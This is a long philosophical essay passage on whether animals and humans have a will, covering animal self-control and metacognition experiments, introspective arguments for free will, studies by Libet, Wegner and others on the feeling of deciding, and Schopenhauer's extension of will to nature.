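Carrying out a decision often means passing up something attractive. In 2021, Alexandra Schnell and colleagues tested whether cuttlefish could do this. Each cuttlefish could see a piece of prawn, which it could eat immediately, and a live shrimp, which it preferred but had to wait for. If it took the prawn, it lost the shrimp. The longest each cuttlefish would wait ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. When the shrimp was visible but never became available, they took the prawn, so they were not merely slow to eat.

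Delayed-gratification tasks are better evidence of persistence than some other tasks said to measure self-control. *The comparative science of "self-control"* discusses a study of 567 animals from 36 species, which used two tasks. In one, an animal had to reach around a transparent cylinder for the food inside instead of bumping into the front. In the other, it had to stop looking for food in the usual place after watching someone move it. The review denies that the results show how self-control evolved. An animal that reaches around a cylinder gives up nothing, because there is only one piece of food and only one way to get it. *Inhibitory control in teleost fish* explains that delayed gratification also requires an active decision between two rewards.

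The cuttlefish did give something up, but a simpler explanation is that they wanted the shrimp more the whole time. Psychologists often assume that the present value *V* of a reward worth *A* after a delay of *D* seconds is

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *k* measures how impatient the animal is. Suppose that the prawn is worth 4 to a cuttlefish, the shrimp is worth 10, *k* is 0.01 and the wait is 100 seconds. At the start, the shrimp is worth 10/2, or 5, which beats the prawn. After 50 seconds only 50 remain, and the shrimp is worth 10/1.5, or about 6.7. Waiting gets easier as time passes, so a cuttlefish that simply follows its strongest desire at each moment will wait to the end without needing any resolution.

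*Waiting for a better possibility*, a study of crows and their relatives, describes such waiting as overriding the tendency to value later rewards less. But the cuttlefish in the example has nothing to override, since the shrimp is worth more to it than the prawn even after the discount. Researchers would get better evidence of sticking to a choice by making the temptation stronger partway through, say by moving the prawn closer after a minute. Suppose the cuttlefish kept waiting because it had already begun, though it would have taken the closer prawn if given a fresh choice with the same time left to wait. It would then be doing something like what Holton has in mind. It might also just be slow to change what it is doing, so researchers would want to see it give up when waiting became pointless.

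*Delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and young children* notes that animals of the same species perform very differently on delayed-gratification tasks. This variation doesn't show that any of them choose, but it does count against Aquinas's claim that all animals of one kind act alike.

### Monkeys that decline a test

People can often tell when they don't know something, and then ask or look it up instead of guessing. Robert Hampton (2001) looked for this ability in rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. On some trials it could decline the test and take a less tasty food instead. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that the monkeys were right more often on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take.

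Hampton's monkeys may have declined memory tests only because they had learned that tests after long delays tend to go badly. A commuter can likewise avoid a road at five o'clock without consulting her own state of mind. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper about an arctic fox that also reviews the work on monkeys, reports that the monkeys did decline more tests after long delays, but also stayed highly accurate at long delays when they could decline. If the delay was equally long each time, they could not have used it to choose which tests to skip, so they were probably using something about their memory.

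Later researchers got similar results with other tasks. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five pictures one after another and asked which of two had come first. The monkeys did worse when the two pictures had appeared close together in the series, and they avoided more of those tests. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes experiments in which monkeys tended to decline the test when they had been shown no picture to remember. This is weaker evidence of looking inward, since a monkey could notice on the screen that the picture was missing.

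David Smith and colleagues argued in 2003 that such findings, together with experiments on perception, show that some animals monitor their own uncertainty. In a typical perception experiment, a monkey judges whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse, and it can skip the trial. It skips mostly when the pattern is near the borderline, where it makes most of its mistakes.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers replied in 2008 that the monkey needs only beliefs and desires about the world, not beliefs about its own mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a right answer earns food worth 10, a wrong answer brings a tedious wait worth −5, and skipping is worth 3. If the pattern looks 90% likely to be dense, answering "dense" is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, so the monkey should answer. If it looks only 50% likely to be dense, either answer is worth 2.5, so the monkey should skip. The probability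 in this calculation is about the pattern, so the monkey can decide whether to skip without thinking that it is unsure.

Carruthers also suggested that some animals have a mechanism that detects when two plans are almost equally strong. It stops the animal from acting on the slightly stronger one and starts a search for more information. Critics answered that this is what they mean by metacognition, a mechanism that checks whether other mental processes are likely to give a right answer. For Carruthers, monitoring a process is different from representing it as a mental state. For example, an autopilot that hands control back to the pilot when two sensors disagree is monitoring its sensors without having a concept of belief.

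Part of this disagreement is over what "metacognition" means. Hampton's monkeys meet part of the definition of introspection, since they seem to use information about how well they remember a picture, which a person watching the same screen doesn't have. It is less clear that they learn anything about their memory. Carruthers suggests that a weak memory may just make them less inclined to take the test. His explanation is simpler and fits the basic results, so these experiments don't establish introspection in the full sense.

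They also concern what monkeys remember and see, not what they intend. To test willing in a comparable way, researchers would need to find out whether a monkey can tell that it has made up its mind. For instance, they could interrupt it before it acts and let it bet on what it is about to do. They would also have to show that the bet itself did not determine what the monkey did.

### Does any of this require feeling?

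The experiments on rats and mice make the best case for a part of willing, because it is hard to explain all their results unless the animals represent an outcome and its value. But different species have passed different tests, so we should not combine evidence of goals in rats, patience in cuttlefish and caution in monkeys to conclude that any one species has a complete will.

The experimenters counted presses, turns, seconds and skipped trials. If an animal could work exactly like a rat but feel nothing, it would press just as often. The tests would still be indirect evidence of experience if these behaviors required it, and some researchers think at least some of them do.

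Dickinson and Balleine have suggested that an animal's bodily needs influence its plans through conscious pleasure and disgust. This hedonic interface theory would explain why a rat often has to taste a food again before it acts on the food's new value. On this view, the rat learns that the food is bad by feeling disgust when it tastes it. But tasting could also update a stored value without any feeling, and the rat would press the lever in the same way.

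*The value of consciousness* (2025) argues that even simple learning from the results of one's actions probably depends on conscious experience. It relies on experiments by Skora and colleagues, who found that people needed to be aware of a shape to learn how to respond to it. If the same is true of rats, a rat that learns to press a lever is conscious of something. But this is far from certain, because people might use awareness for a job that a rat's brain does in another way. Researchers still disagree about how monkeys' ability to monitor their memories relates to consciousness, according to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*.

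Even if the argument works for rats, being conscious of a shape or a taste is different from feeling oneself decide. None of these experiments tests for the feeling Hume called the will, which accompanies the start of a movement. A rat might be disgusted by the sugar and turn away from the lever without feeling itself decide to.

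## Does introspection show people that they have a will?

A rat cannot report whether it felt itself decide, but people can, and many of them would say that this settles whether they have a will. Spelled out, the argument from introspection runs:

1. When I decide to do something and then do it, I am aware of willing it.
2. I am also aware that my willing moves my body, and that I could have willed something else.
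3. Whatever I am aware of in myself in this way is really there.
4. So I have a will, and it is free.

In 1941, the philosopher Ledger Wood summarized the argument from introspection to freedom as "I feel myself free, therefore, I am free." Caruso quotes this line in *Consciousness and Free Will* to attack it.

The argument relies on three separate claims about what people find when they look inward:

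- I am willing something.
- My willing moves my body.
- I could have willed otherwise.

A person who wills things, and whose willing moves her body, has a will. Whether she could have willed otherwise matters only for whether her will is free. A person can also be right about one of these things and wrong about another. Hume's paralysed man, for example, seems to be right that he is trying to move his arm but wrong that he is moving it.

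### The Norwegian prize question

In 1837 the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences announced an essay competition on whether anyone could prove the freedom of the human will from self-consciousness. Steinsholt recounts in *Arthur Schopenhauer Kan Menneskets frie Villie bevises af dets Selvbevidsthed?* that the society received three entries. In January 1839 it gave its gold medal to Arthur Schopenhauer, then almost unknown, who had answered that no one could.

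Schopenhauer imagines a man in the street at six in the evening, after work, who tells himself that he could go for a walk, or to his club, or to the theatre, or even run out of the town gate and never come back. The man thinks that all of this is up to him, and that he is going home to his wife just as freely. Schopenhauer compares him to water in a pond that tells itself it could make high waves or rush downhill, but is freely choosing to lie still. Water can do those things, but only in a storm or on a slope.

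Schopenhauer accepts that people know from self-consciousness that they can do what they will. If a man wills to turn left or right, he does so. The mistake is to conclude from "If he had willed to go to the theatre, he would have gone" that "He could have willed to go to the theatre". A man who loathes the theatre might be unable to will to go, even though nobody would stop him.

In *Necessity, responsibility and character*, Janaway (2012) explains why Schopenhauer thought that more careful introspection would not show people that their willing is free. "Free" ordinarily means "in accordance with one's own will". Applied to willing itself, this leads to a regress like Locke's, in which every will needs another will behind it. So Schopenhauer takes "free" to mean "not necessary", and calls something necessary if it follows from a sufficient ground, such as a cause. To know that his willing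 was free, a person would have to know that it had no sufficient ground. But when he looks inward, he finds only his desires, fears and decisions, not their connection to whatever produced them. If asked what his willing depends on, he will say that it depends on him. Schopenhauer thinks this adds nothing, because the person can no longer tell himself and his will apart.

This seems right whether or not determinism is true. Schopenhauer then looks beyond self-consciousness and argues that the man's willing must be necessary, because every event has a cause that necessitates it. This argument is less convincing. He follows Kant in thinking that people can know this principle without investigating the world, but many physicists now think that some events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, have no such cause.

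Schopenhauer also imagines the man trying to prove him wrong. In an English version quoted in Sloww's *Willing will*, a summary of the essay, the man notices the philosopher standing behind him and does one of the things on his list, such as going to the theatre. Schopenhauer replies that the wish to contradict him would then be the motive that forced the man to go. The trip could neither refute nor confirm Schopenhauer's view, because he can attribute it to that motive and a believer in free will can describe it as a free response to a challenge.

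For Schopenhauer, Janaway explains, an act of will is the willed bodily action itself, not a mental event that causes the body to move. This view avoids the question of whether willing moves the body, but it is hard to see how it can account for the paralysed man, who seems to will something without moving.

Janaway also asks why Schopenhauer trusts the feeling that we are responsible for what we did, but not the feeling that nothing caused us to act, which he considers an illusion. Schopenhauer thinks we are really responsible for our characters, which our actions reveal. Both feelings come from introspection, so he needs a reason to treat them differently, as does anyone who accepts some introspective claims about the will and rejects others.

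### Is feeling free evidence of being free?

In *Can we know that we have free will by introspection?* (1960), the philosopher Keith Lehrer defended the view that we can, which Schopenhauer had denied. C. A. Campbell had reported that he could not help believing that it was up to him, there and then, which of two open possibilities he adopted. Lehrer found the same in himself and could not believe that other people did not.

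Carl Hempel had raised an objection two years earlier. He imagined a timid man in a hypnotist's audience who stands up and makes a speech because he was told to while under hypnosis. The man may sincerely say he felt completely free. According to Capes's *Libertarianism and Agentive Experience*, Lehrer replied that an experience can be good evidence for something even if it sometimes misleads. People occasionally misjudge what they see, but they still have good reason to trust their eyes. The hypnotised man should distrust his feeling if he knows he has been to a hypnotist, but most people have no such reason to distrust theirs.

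Peter van Inwagen's version of the objection is harder to answer. Suppose Martians put a tiny device in each person's brain at birth, and it causes every decision the person makes according to a fixed table. People could not discover the device by looking inward. Van Inwagen argues that if introspection could show people that they were free, it could also show them that they had no such device, and it obviously can't.

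Capes answers with the example of a striped animal in a zoo enclosure. It looks like a zebra, which is evidence that it is one, but not evidence that it isn't a mule with painted stripes, since a painted mule would look the same. So an experience can support a conclusion without supporting everything that follows from that conclusion. Similarly, Capes thinks that feeling free gives people some reason to believe they are free, even though the feeling isn't evidence against the Martian scenario.

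How much reason does it give? Suppose someone isn't sure whether earlier causes determine her choices. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, feeling free should change the odds that they don't as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × *P*(feeling free | not determined) / *P*(feeling free | determined)

If people would feel equally free either way, as Hempel's and van Inwagen's examples suggest, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. The feeling may still help to distinguish choosing from sneezing or being pushed, as stripes help to distinguish a zebra from a lion. Visitors can dismiss the possibility of a painted mule because they know that zoos rarely paint mules, but nobody has comparable independent knowledge of how often earlier causes determine people's choices. Capes says that he knows of no compelling evidence for determinism. That is a fair point, but it makes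 the case for free will depend mainly on the lack of evidence rather than on the feeling.

Capes also argues that the feeling cannot show what free will requires. Libertarians about free will hold that people have it and that it requires choices that earlier causes do not determine. Even if people could feel that nothing determined their choices, they could not learn from this that free will requires undetermined choices. Some philosophers doubt that people could feel that their choices are undetermined. Tim Bayne compares this to experiencing the date on which the Taj Mahal was completed, and Holton says he has no idea what such an experience would be like.

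Caruso thinks the argument from introspection depends on a picture of the mind, going back to Descartes, in which people are conscious of everything in their minds and cannot be wrong about it. On this picture, people would notice anything in their minds that determined a choice, so if they notice nothing, they can conclude that nothing did. Caruso argues that psychologists have shown this picture to be false. If a hypnotist tells a woman to crawl on the floor when she wakes, she does so, and when asked why, she may say she thinks she has lost an earring. This is confabulation, an invented account of one's own states or reasons that seems sincere. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, details of the situation affected people's judgments, but people gave other reasons when asked to explain those judgments.

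Some of the research Caruso cites has not held up. He lists a 1998 paper by Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg, which reported that people did better at trivia questions after thinking about professors. In 2018, O'Donnell and colleagues published repeat experiments from 23 laboratories with more than 4,000 participants, and the overall effect was close to zero. The hypnosis cases are still enough to support his main point, that people can be wrong about their own reasons. Introspection is therefore not infallible, which refutes the third step of the argument from introspection as worded above. But Lehrer and Capes don't need it to be infallible. The woman on the floor seems to be right that she is crawling on purpose, even though she is wrong about why.

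In *How Do We Know That We Are Free?*, O'Connor (2019) believes that people are free but does not want to rest this belief on experience. He thinks that resting it on experience requires assuming that people in every culture have the experience, that the experience produces the belief and not the other way round, that the experience is reliably connected to actual choosing, and that people infer that others are free from their own freedom. He doesn't think researchers have refuted any of these assumptions, but he finds them much less obvious than the assumptions people make when they trust their senses.

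O'Connor compares belief in freedom to the belief that nature is orderly. Scientists take it for granted that events have regular causes, rather than establishing this before they investigate. He suggests that people similarly assume that they and others are free when they deal with one another, and that they are entitled to do so without evidence. This may explain why the belief is so hard to give up. But people could find a belief natural and indispensable even if it were false. The success of physics also gives us a reason to think nature is orderly, and there is no clear counterpart to this reason in the case of free will. If O'Connor is right, introspection was never the main ground for believing in freedom.

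### What do people say who have no theory to defend?

Philosophers who describe what choosing feels like usually describe something that fits their own theory. Campbell, a libertarian, reported that choosing feels like having open possibilities. John Stuart Mill, who believed that free choice and determinism are compatible, said that when people imagine having acted otherwise, they always imagine some earlier difference, such as knowing something they hadn't known.

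In *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004) surveyed 96 students who had not studied the problem of free will. They asked the students to imagine having made a tough decision and thinking, "I could have chosen otherwise," and then to say what they would mean by it. 62% chose an answer saying that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. Another 35% said that they could have chosen otherwise even if everything had been exactly the same, and 3% chose neither answer.

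The researchers also asked twelve people to say their thoughts aloud as they chose between three apartments. They said things like "Hardwood floors" and "that's too far", and did not mention a self that settled an otherwise open question. Honoria Wells had found something similar in 1927. She and five other trained observers learned the tastes of eight liquids, then repeatedly chose which of two to drink and described everything they noticed. One reported that a liquid called Ziv seemed to draw her and that she seemed passive. Wells's observers later reported a sense of their own activity only after she had told them to pay close attention to something they seemed to be missing, and they described it in terms from the theories they had studied.

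Wells compared the observers to beginners who have to learn what to look for through a microscope. She may be right, since people often miss things until someone points them out. But a second person can look through the microscope and check what the beginner sees, while nobody could check whether the observers had learned to notice a feeling they already had or had started to have a new one.

These studies are small, and the survey asked students what they would mean by a sentence, not what they felt while choosing. Later work points the other way. Capes reports that Deery and colleagues (2013) asked people to choose between two charities, and that most said they had felt able to choose either one. Some evidence also suggests that people without philosophical training regard their choices as undetermined. *Introspection and the phenomenology of free will* (Horgan and Timmons, 2011) discusses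 how introspective methods might be improved to answer such questions, for instance by combining them with other kinds of evidence.

Even if a large majority agreed, they probably wouldn't be reporting something they had observed. A person who says that she would have chosen differently with different desires is making a prediction, probably based on what she has done in the past. A person who says she could have chosen differently with exactly the same desires would need to know that no hidden cause was at work, and she can't see that by looking inward.

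### When does someone feel herself decide?

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* (1983), Benjamin Libet and colleagues tried to time the moment when people feel themselves decide to move. Six students watched a spot of light go round a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and flexed a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Libet's team recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp and averaged it over sets of about 40 movements, because the signal before a single movement is too faint to pick out.

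When the students had not planned the movement in advance, a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, began about 550 milliseconds before their muscles became active. They reported first wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before the muscle activity. Libet concluded that the brain begins a voluntary movement before the person knows about it, though he thought the person might still be able to stop it in the remaining time.

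The students may have misjudged when they first wanted to move. William Banks and Eve Isham (2009) had people press a button, and played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds afterward to make the press seem later than it was. People said they had decided later when the beep came later. The beep couldn't have changed when they decided, because it came after the press, so they apparently inferred the time of the decision partly from when they thought they had pressed the button.

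It is also unclear whether the build-up is a decision. Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller (2010) asked people to decide, after a tone, whether to press a key, and found no more build-up before decisions to press than before decisions not to.

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene explained the build-up differently in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement* (2012). In their model, a level of activity *x* drifts up and down, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. In each short period Δ*t*, it changes by

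Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a weak, constant push from the instruction to move at some point, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, and *ξ* is random noise, whose size depends on *c*. Without noise, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*, where the push and the leak balance. If *I* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, for example, that level is 0.2. If the threshold is 0.3, the person moves only when a run of random fluctuations carries *x* over it.

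In this model, movements happen when fluctuating activity reaches a threshold, so averaging the activity before each movement produces a gradual rise, even though no decision was made when the rise began. Schurger's team tested this by playing clicks at random moments while people waited to move, and asking them to respond as quickly as possible. The fastest responses tended to follow a build-up like the one before voluntary movements, as would be expected if activity was already near the threshold when the click came. On this account, the decision to move *now* comes when activity crosses the threshold, which may be close to the time people report.

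The model does not explain every finding of this kind. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, several seconds before they were aware of deciding. But the predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A slight leaning towards one button would be enough to explain this.

Two later studies narrow what Libet's results can show. Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021) pooled the research and found roughly the same order of events as Libet. However, only six studies had measured the gap between the build-up and the felt intention, and the estimate of its size was very uncertain. Maoz and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose between two charities. In some trials the choice could decide which charity got a large donation, and in others both charities would benefit equally either way. The usual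 build-up appeared before the choices that made no difference, but was absent or much weaker before the ones that mattered.

Libet's students had also agreed, before the clock started, to flex their wrists at some point in the next few seconds, and they were presumably aware of agreeing. The experiment timed an urge to carry out that plan, much like the moment when James's sleeper finds herself getting up. Even if the urge came after the brain had started the movement, the earlier agreement could still be part of why the wrist moved at all.

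### Feeling that one did something

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested whether people can feel that they caused something another person did. A student and a second person, secretly working for the researchers, rested their hands on a small board attached to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over pictures of small objects. They stopped about every 30 seconds, and each rated how much they had intended the stop, from 0 (simply allowed it to happen) to 100 (fully intended it). Through headphones, the student heard words such as "swan", supposedly as a distraction. On some trials, the researchers had told the second person to force the cursor to stop on the picture of a swan.

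The ratings averaged roughly 60 when the student heard the word one or five seconds before a forced stop, and roughly 45 when the student heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. Wegner concluded that people infer that they willed something when a matching thought comes just before it and they see no other likely cause. In his view, they don't feel the will at work.

Wegner and colleagues found a similar effect in 2004. People watched themselves in a mirror while someone standing behind them put her arms forward where their own arms would normally be. If they heard the instructions for the movements in advance, they reported more control over the arms, but their average rating rose only from about 2 to about 3 on a seven-point scale.

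The cursor was under shared control, so the students had good reason to be unsure who had stopped it. Their ratings moved by about 15 points near the middle of the scale, so few of them can have been certain that they had done it. This shows that the feeling of having caused something depends partly on interpretation. But the fact that people often misjudge distances in fog doesn't mean they always misjudge them. A woman who picks up a cup alone in her kitchen is in a much better position to know that she did it.

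Surgeons can produce the feeling of willing more directly. *Movement Intention after Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget et al., 2009) describes seven patients who were awake during brain tumour surgery. When the surgeons passed a weak current through part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients said they wanted to move a hand, an arm or a foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved or spoken, though their muscles showed no activity. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied having done so.

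Seven people with brain tumours are a small and unusual group, and the researchers had to rely on short answers given in an operating theatre. But in 2020 Fornia and colleagues reported a related effect, in which stimulating the premotor cortex while patients moved a hand could stop the movement without the patients noticing. People can evidently be wrong about whether their bodies are moving, even when they feel no doubt.

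It is much less clear that Desmurget's patients were wrong about what they wanted. The current may have given them a real urge to move, which they reported correctly, just as someone whose hunger comes from an injected hormone really is hungry. An urge also differs from a decision, so a patient who felt a strong desire to lick his lips had not necessarily decided to lick them.

### Defending the wrong face

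People can also be wrong about which choice they made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces. Each person pointed to the face they found more attractive, and the experimenter usually handed them that photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph.

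People noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even counting those who later said they had suspected something. The rest often gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. One man who had chosen a woman without earrings explained that he liked earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. In 2010 they found it again with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

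Some participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite to say so. They also had little reason to remember which of two strangers they had preferred, and Hobbes and Bratman usually have weightier decisions in mind when they write about the will. But choice blindness isn't limited to trivial preferences. In a 2012 study by Hall and colleagues, 69% of people accepted at least one reversed version of their own answers to a survey on moral questions.

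Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with photographs, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. People noticed the swap in 80% of these cases. This suggests that people often could know how they chose but don't usually pay attention. But the interview may only have helped them remember the face.

In all of these experiments, people described a choice they had already made. Someone can be wrong about which face she picked a minute ago and still know that she is reaching for a photograph while she does it.

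### Knowing one's own decisions by interpretation

Peter Carruthers, who explained the monkeys' skipped trials without appealing to introspection, thinks that people know their own decisions less directly than it seems. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people interpret themselves with the same ability they use to interpret others. Besides their behavior and circumstances, they can draw on evidence they lack about others, such as the words they say to themselves, their mental images and their bodily feelings. They interpret this evidence so fast that they don't notice doing it, and it seems to them that they see their decisions directly.

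Carruthers also argues that what people are conscious of when they seem to decide isn't the decision. Suppose the woman in bed says to herself, "Right, I'm getting up." A decision is supposed to settle the matter, but these words get her up only if something further happens, for example if she believes she has decided and wants to be someone who does what she has decided. So the words are not the decision. If she did decide, she did so unconsciously, either before she said the words or as a result of them. James's example supports this argument, since the woman tells herself that she must get up and still stays in bed.

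Carruthers's view explains why people make mistakes when the clues are misleading. The crawling woman, the shopper with the wrong jam and the people who heard late beeps all gave accounts that fitted the evidence they had. But we would also expect these mistakes if people had some direct access to their decisions and guessed the rest.

One objection comes from studies in which people carry a beeper and write down what was in their minds when it went off. Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) collected such reports from 30 students, who described a definite thought without any words or images in roughly a fifth of the samples. If the students were right, people sometimes know what they are thinking without any inner speech or images to interpret. Carruthers can reply that the students interpreted something else, such as where they were and what they had just been doing, without realizing it. This reply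 seems hard to test.

Another objection is that people don't usually find out what they intend by looking for evidence. A woman asked whether she will have tea or coffee doesn't study herself to discover the answer. She thinks about tea and coffee and makes up her mind. This seems true, and it explains why she can often answer with authority. But making up her mind is different from knowing that she has made it up, and Locke's drunkard may not know whether he has really resolved to stop drinking.

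If Carruthers is right, people can still know what they have decided by interpreting evidence, much as a doctor can know from an X-ray that a bone is broken. They are more likely to be wrong when the evidence is misleading, as the doctor would be if someone had switched the films. This knowledge meets part of the earlier definition of introspection, because other people can't hear what someone says to herself. But it is indirect, and the argument from introspection requires direct observation of the will.

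### Which claims survive?

Of the claims people make from introspection, "I am willing something" is the best supported, provided it doesn't mean that people are infallible or can directly observe a mental act. The errors the experiments found were mostly about when people decided, why they acted, what they had chosen earlier, or whether their bodies had moved. The hypnotised woman knows that she is trying to crawl, and Desmurget's patients seem to have known that they felt like moving. People are least reliable at telling deciding to do something from only wanting or hoping to, which matters a good deal if willing requires settling on something.

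People are probably right that their willing moves their bodies, but introspection doesn't show it. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers ask some people, chosen at random, to decide exactly when and where they will do something they already intend to do. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests of such plans and found that people who made them were considerably more successful in carrying out their goals than people who didn't, by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. The philosopher Alfred Mele has argued from research of this kind that conscious intentions affect what people do. A sceptic can reply that an unconscious process caused the actions and the conscious plan only accompanied it. Even if so, something in these people settled what they would do and helped bring it about.

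O'Connor adds that scientists could hardly show that people's conscious purposes never guide their actions. Researchers who design an experiment, run it and report the results rely on having done what they meant to do. If they had not done what they meant to, nobody would have much reason to trust the results. This is a good argument against the claim that conscious purposes never matter, but it doesn't show that they matter in any particular case. O'Connor also points out that it doesn't support libertarian free will.

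Introspection does not establish that people could have willed otherwise. As Campbell and Lehrer understood this claim, introspection would have to reveal that no hidden cause was sufficient for the choice, and Schopenhauer seems right that it can't. Mill took the claim to mean that people would have chosen differently with different information or desires. People often know this, but mainly from experience of how they behave. List's account of alternatives doesn't support the introspective claim either, since he argues for alternatives from the way we explain actions.

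People can be badly wrong about the causes of their actions and still have a will. Suppose a man believes he bought a large car because it was safe, when he really bought it to impress his neighbours. He is mistaken about his reason, but he compared several cars, settled on one and paid for it. If Carruthers is right and the real decision was unconscious, it was still a decision. It would be different if researchers found that nothing in people settles what they will do, or that whatever settles it has no effect on their later behaviour, but none of the experiments on the feeling of willing found either. Unless we follow Hume and define the will by the feeling, these experiments mainly count against people's authority to say how their own wills work.

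## Can people infer from their own will to a will in other things?

Even if introspection shows people that they will things, each of them learns this about only one person. To attribute a will to a neighbour, a dog or a stone, they have to rely on some likeness between that thing and themselves. Arthur Schopenhauer took this kind of reasoning about as far as it can go. In *The World As Will And Idea* (1909), R. B. Haldane and J. Kemp's translation of a book he finished in 1818, he argues from his own will to a will in everything, including magnets and falling stones. (Later translators call the book *The World as Will and Representation*.)

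### From one body to the whole of nature

Schopenhauer thought that scientists can state exactly how a stone falls but take gravity itself for granted. He compared the philosopher who reads their explanations to a man at a party where each guest introduces the next as a friend or cousin. The man says he is delighted each time, but keeps wondering what he himself has to do with any of them.

Schopenhauer uses the word "idea" for a thing as it appears to someone who perceives it, and he asks whether things are anything more than that. He thinks people could never find out if they were purely observers, without bodies. But each person has a body and knows it in two ways. A woman can see her arm go up just as she sees a branch go up, and she also knows the movement from within, as something she wills. He holds that the act of will and the bodily action are a single event, known in these two ways.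 He offers no proof of this because he thinks people have no more direct knowledge to derive it from.

His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. I know my own body both as an object and from within.
2. What I know from within is will.
3. As objects, other things are like my body, since they also fill space and have effects.
4. Either other things have an inner nature too, or they are mere appearances and my body is the only real thing.
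5. They are not mere appearances.
6. Will is the only inner nature that anyone knows or can conceive of.
7. So the inner nature of other things is will.

Schopenhauer admits that he cannot prove the fifth step. He compares the opposite view to a small frontier fortress that an army cannot capture but can safely march past, because the soldiers inside can never get out. Setting that view aside seems fair, since hardly anyone doubts that stones are real. The fourth step is more doubtful, because a stone might be real without having anything in it that corresponds to what people know from within.

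The will that he attributes to stones is also much less than a human will. He calls it an "insane opinion" that a stone moves because of a motive it knows about. He even denies that deciding on a future action is an act of will, and calls it only a thought about what one will later will. In his view, then, the woman who decides at midnight to get up at seven hasn't willed anything yet. Without decisions, motives and knowledge, a stone can share only blind striving with her. His comparison therefore leaves out the power to settle on a course of action, which is half of what people ordinarily mean by "will".

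### Why he calls gravity "will"

In section 22, Schopenhauer acknowledges that he is stretching the word "will". He is naming a class of things after its most important member, much as people in some places call every fizzy drink a Coke. He doesn't expect gravity to deliberate, just as they don't expect lemonade to taste of cola. He warns that readers who go on using "will" only for willing guided by reason will always misunderstand him.

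Schopenhauer calls this inner nature "will", rather than "force" or a new word, because he thinks people know will directly, whereas they get the concept of force from watching objects act on each other. If they had only inferred that this inner nature exists, he says, any name would do, like *x* for an unknown quantity. He therefore explains force as a kind of will, which is "infinitely better known", rather than will as a kind of force.

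This reply works for his own body, where he may know will directly, but not for the stone, where he only infers it. By his own standard, then, the name he gives to the stone's inner nature matters only if that inference is already sound, and choosing the word "will" cannot make it sound.

Schopenhauer extends the word "will" to other things much as people extend "heat" to fires that nobody feels. Physicists could check whether a fire and a warm hand have the same thing in them, but Schopenhauer rules out any such check for the will. He compares people who study things from outside to a man who walks around a castle looking for a way in and ends up sketching the walls. If a stone's inner nature were nothing like Schopenhauer's own, nobody could find out.

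### Spinoza's stone

In a letter to G. H. Schuller in October 1674, the philosopher Baruch Spinoza imagined a thrown stone that becomes able to think. It knows that it is trying to keep moving, but it knows nothing of the throw. Spinoza says that it would believe itself completely free and think that it kept moving only because it wanted to. He thought that human freedom is the same illusion, because people are conscious of their desires and ignorant of what causes them. He gives the examples of a baby who thinks it freely wants milk and a drunk man who thinks he freely says things he later regrets.

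Schopenhauer's comment that "the stone would be right" does not contradict Spinoza, because Schopenhauer has changed what the stone believes. In his retelling, it believes that it is moving of its own will, and he leaves out the belief that it is free. He agrees with Spinoza that the stone has to move as it does and people have to act as they do. In his view, the throw does for the stone what a motive does for a person. A person's action follows from the motive together with her character, and the stone's flight follows from the throw together with qualities such as its weight and rigidity. So both philosophers would say that the stone is wrong if it thinks nothing outside it set it moving.

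Schopenhauer and Spinoza disagree about whether the endeavour that the stone notices is a will. Schopenhauer thinks the stone had a will all along and that consciousness would only reveal it. Spinoza, in his *Ethics*, holds that everything endeavours to go on existing, but he calls this endeavour "will" only when it relates to the mind alone. He would presumably say that an ordinary, unthinking stone has an endeavour but no will.

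They also reason in opposite directions. Spinoza starts with the stone, where the necessity is obvious, and concludes that people act from necessity too. Schopenhauer starts with people, who know their willing from within, and concludes that there is something similar behind the necessity in the stone. Spinoza's direction seems safer because he needs only the claim that people, like stones, have causes acting on them, and there is plenty of evidence for that. Schopenhauer needs the claim that stones have an inner side. The story cannot support this claim, because Spinoza stipulated that the stone was aware of an endeavour. Physicists say that a real stone keeps its speed and direction unless a force acts on it, and they don't need to mention an endeavour.

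### Generalising from one case

Duncan Pritchard objects to inferring other people's minds from one's own because nobody can legitimately reach a general conclusion from "a single (and apparently unrepresentative) case". The objection seems even more serious for an inference from one human body to the whole of nature.

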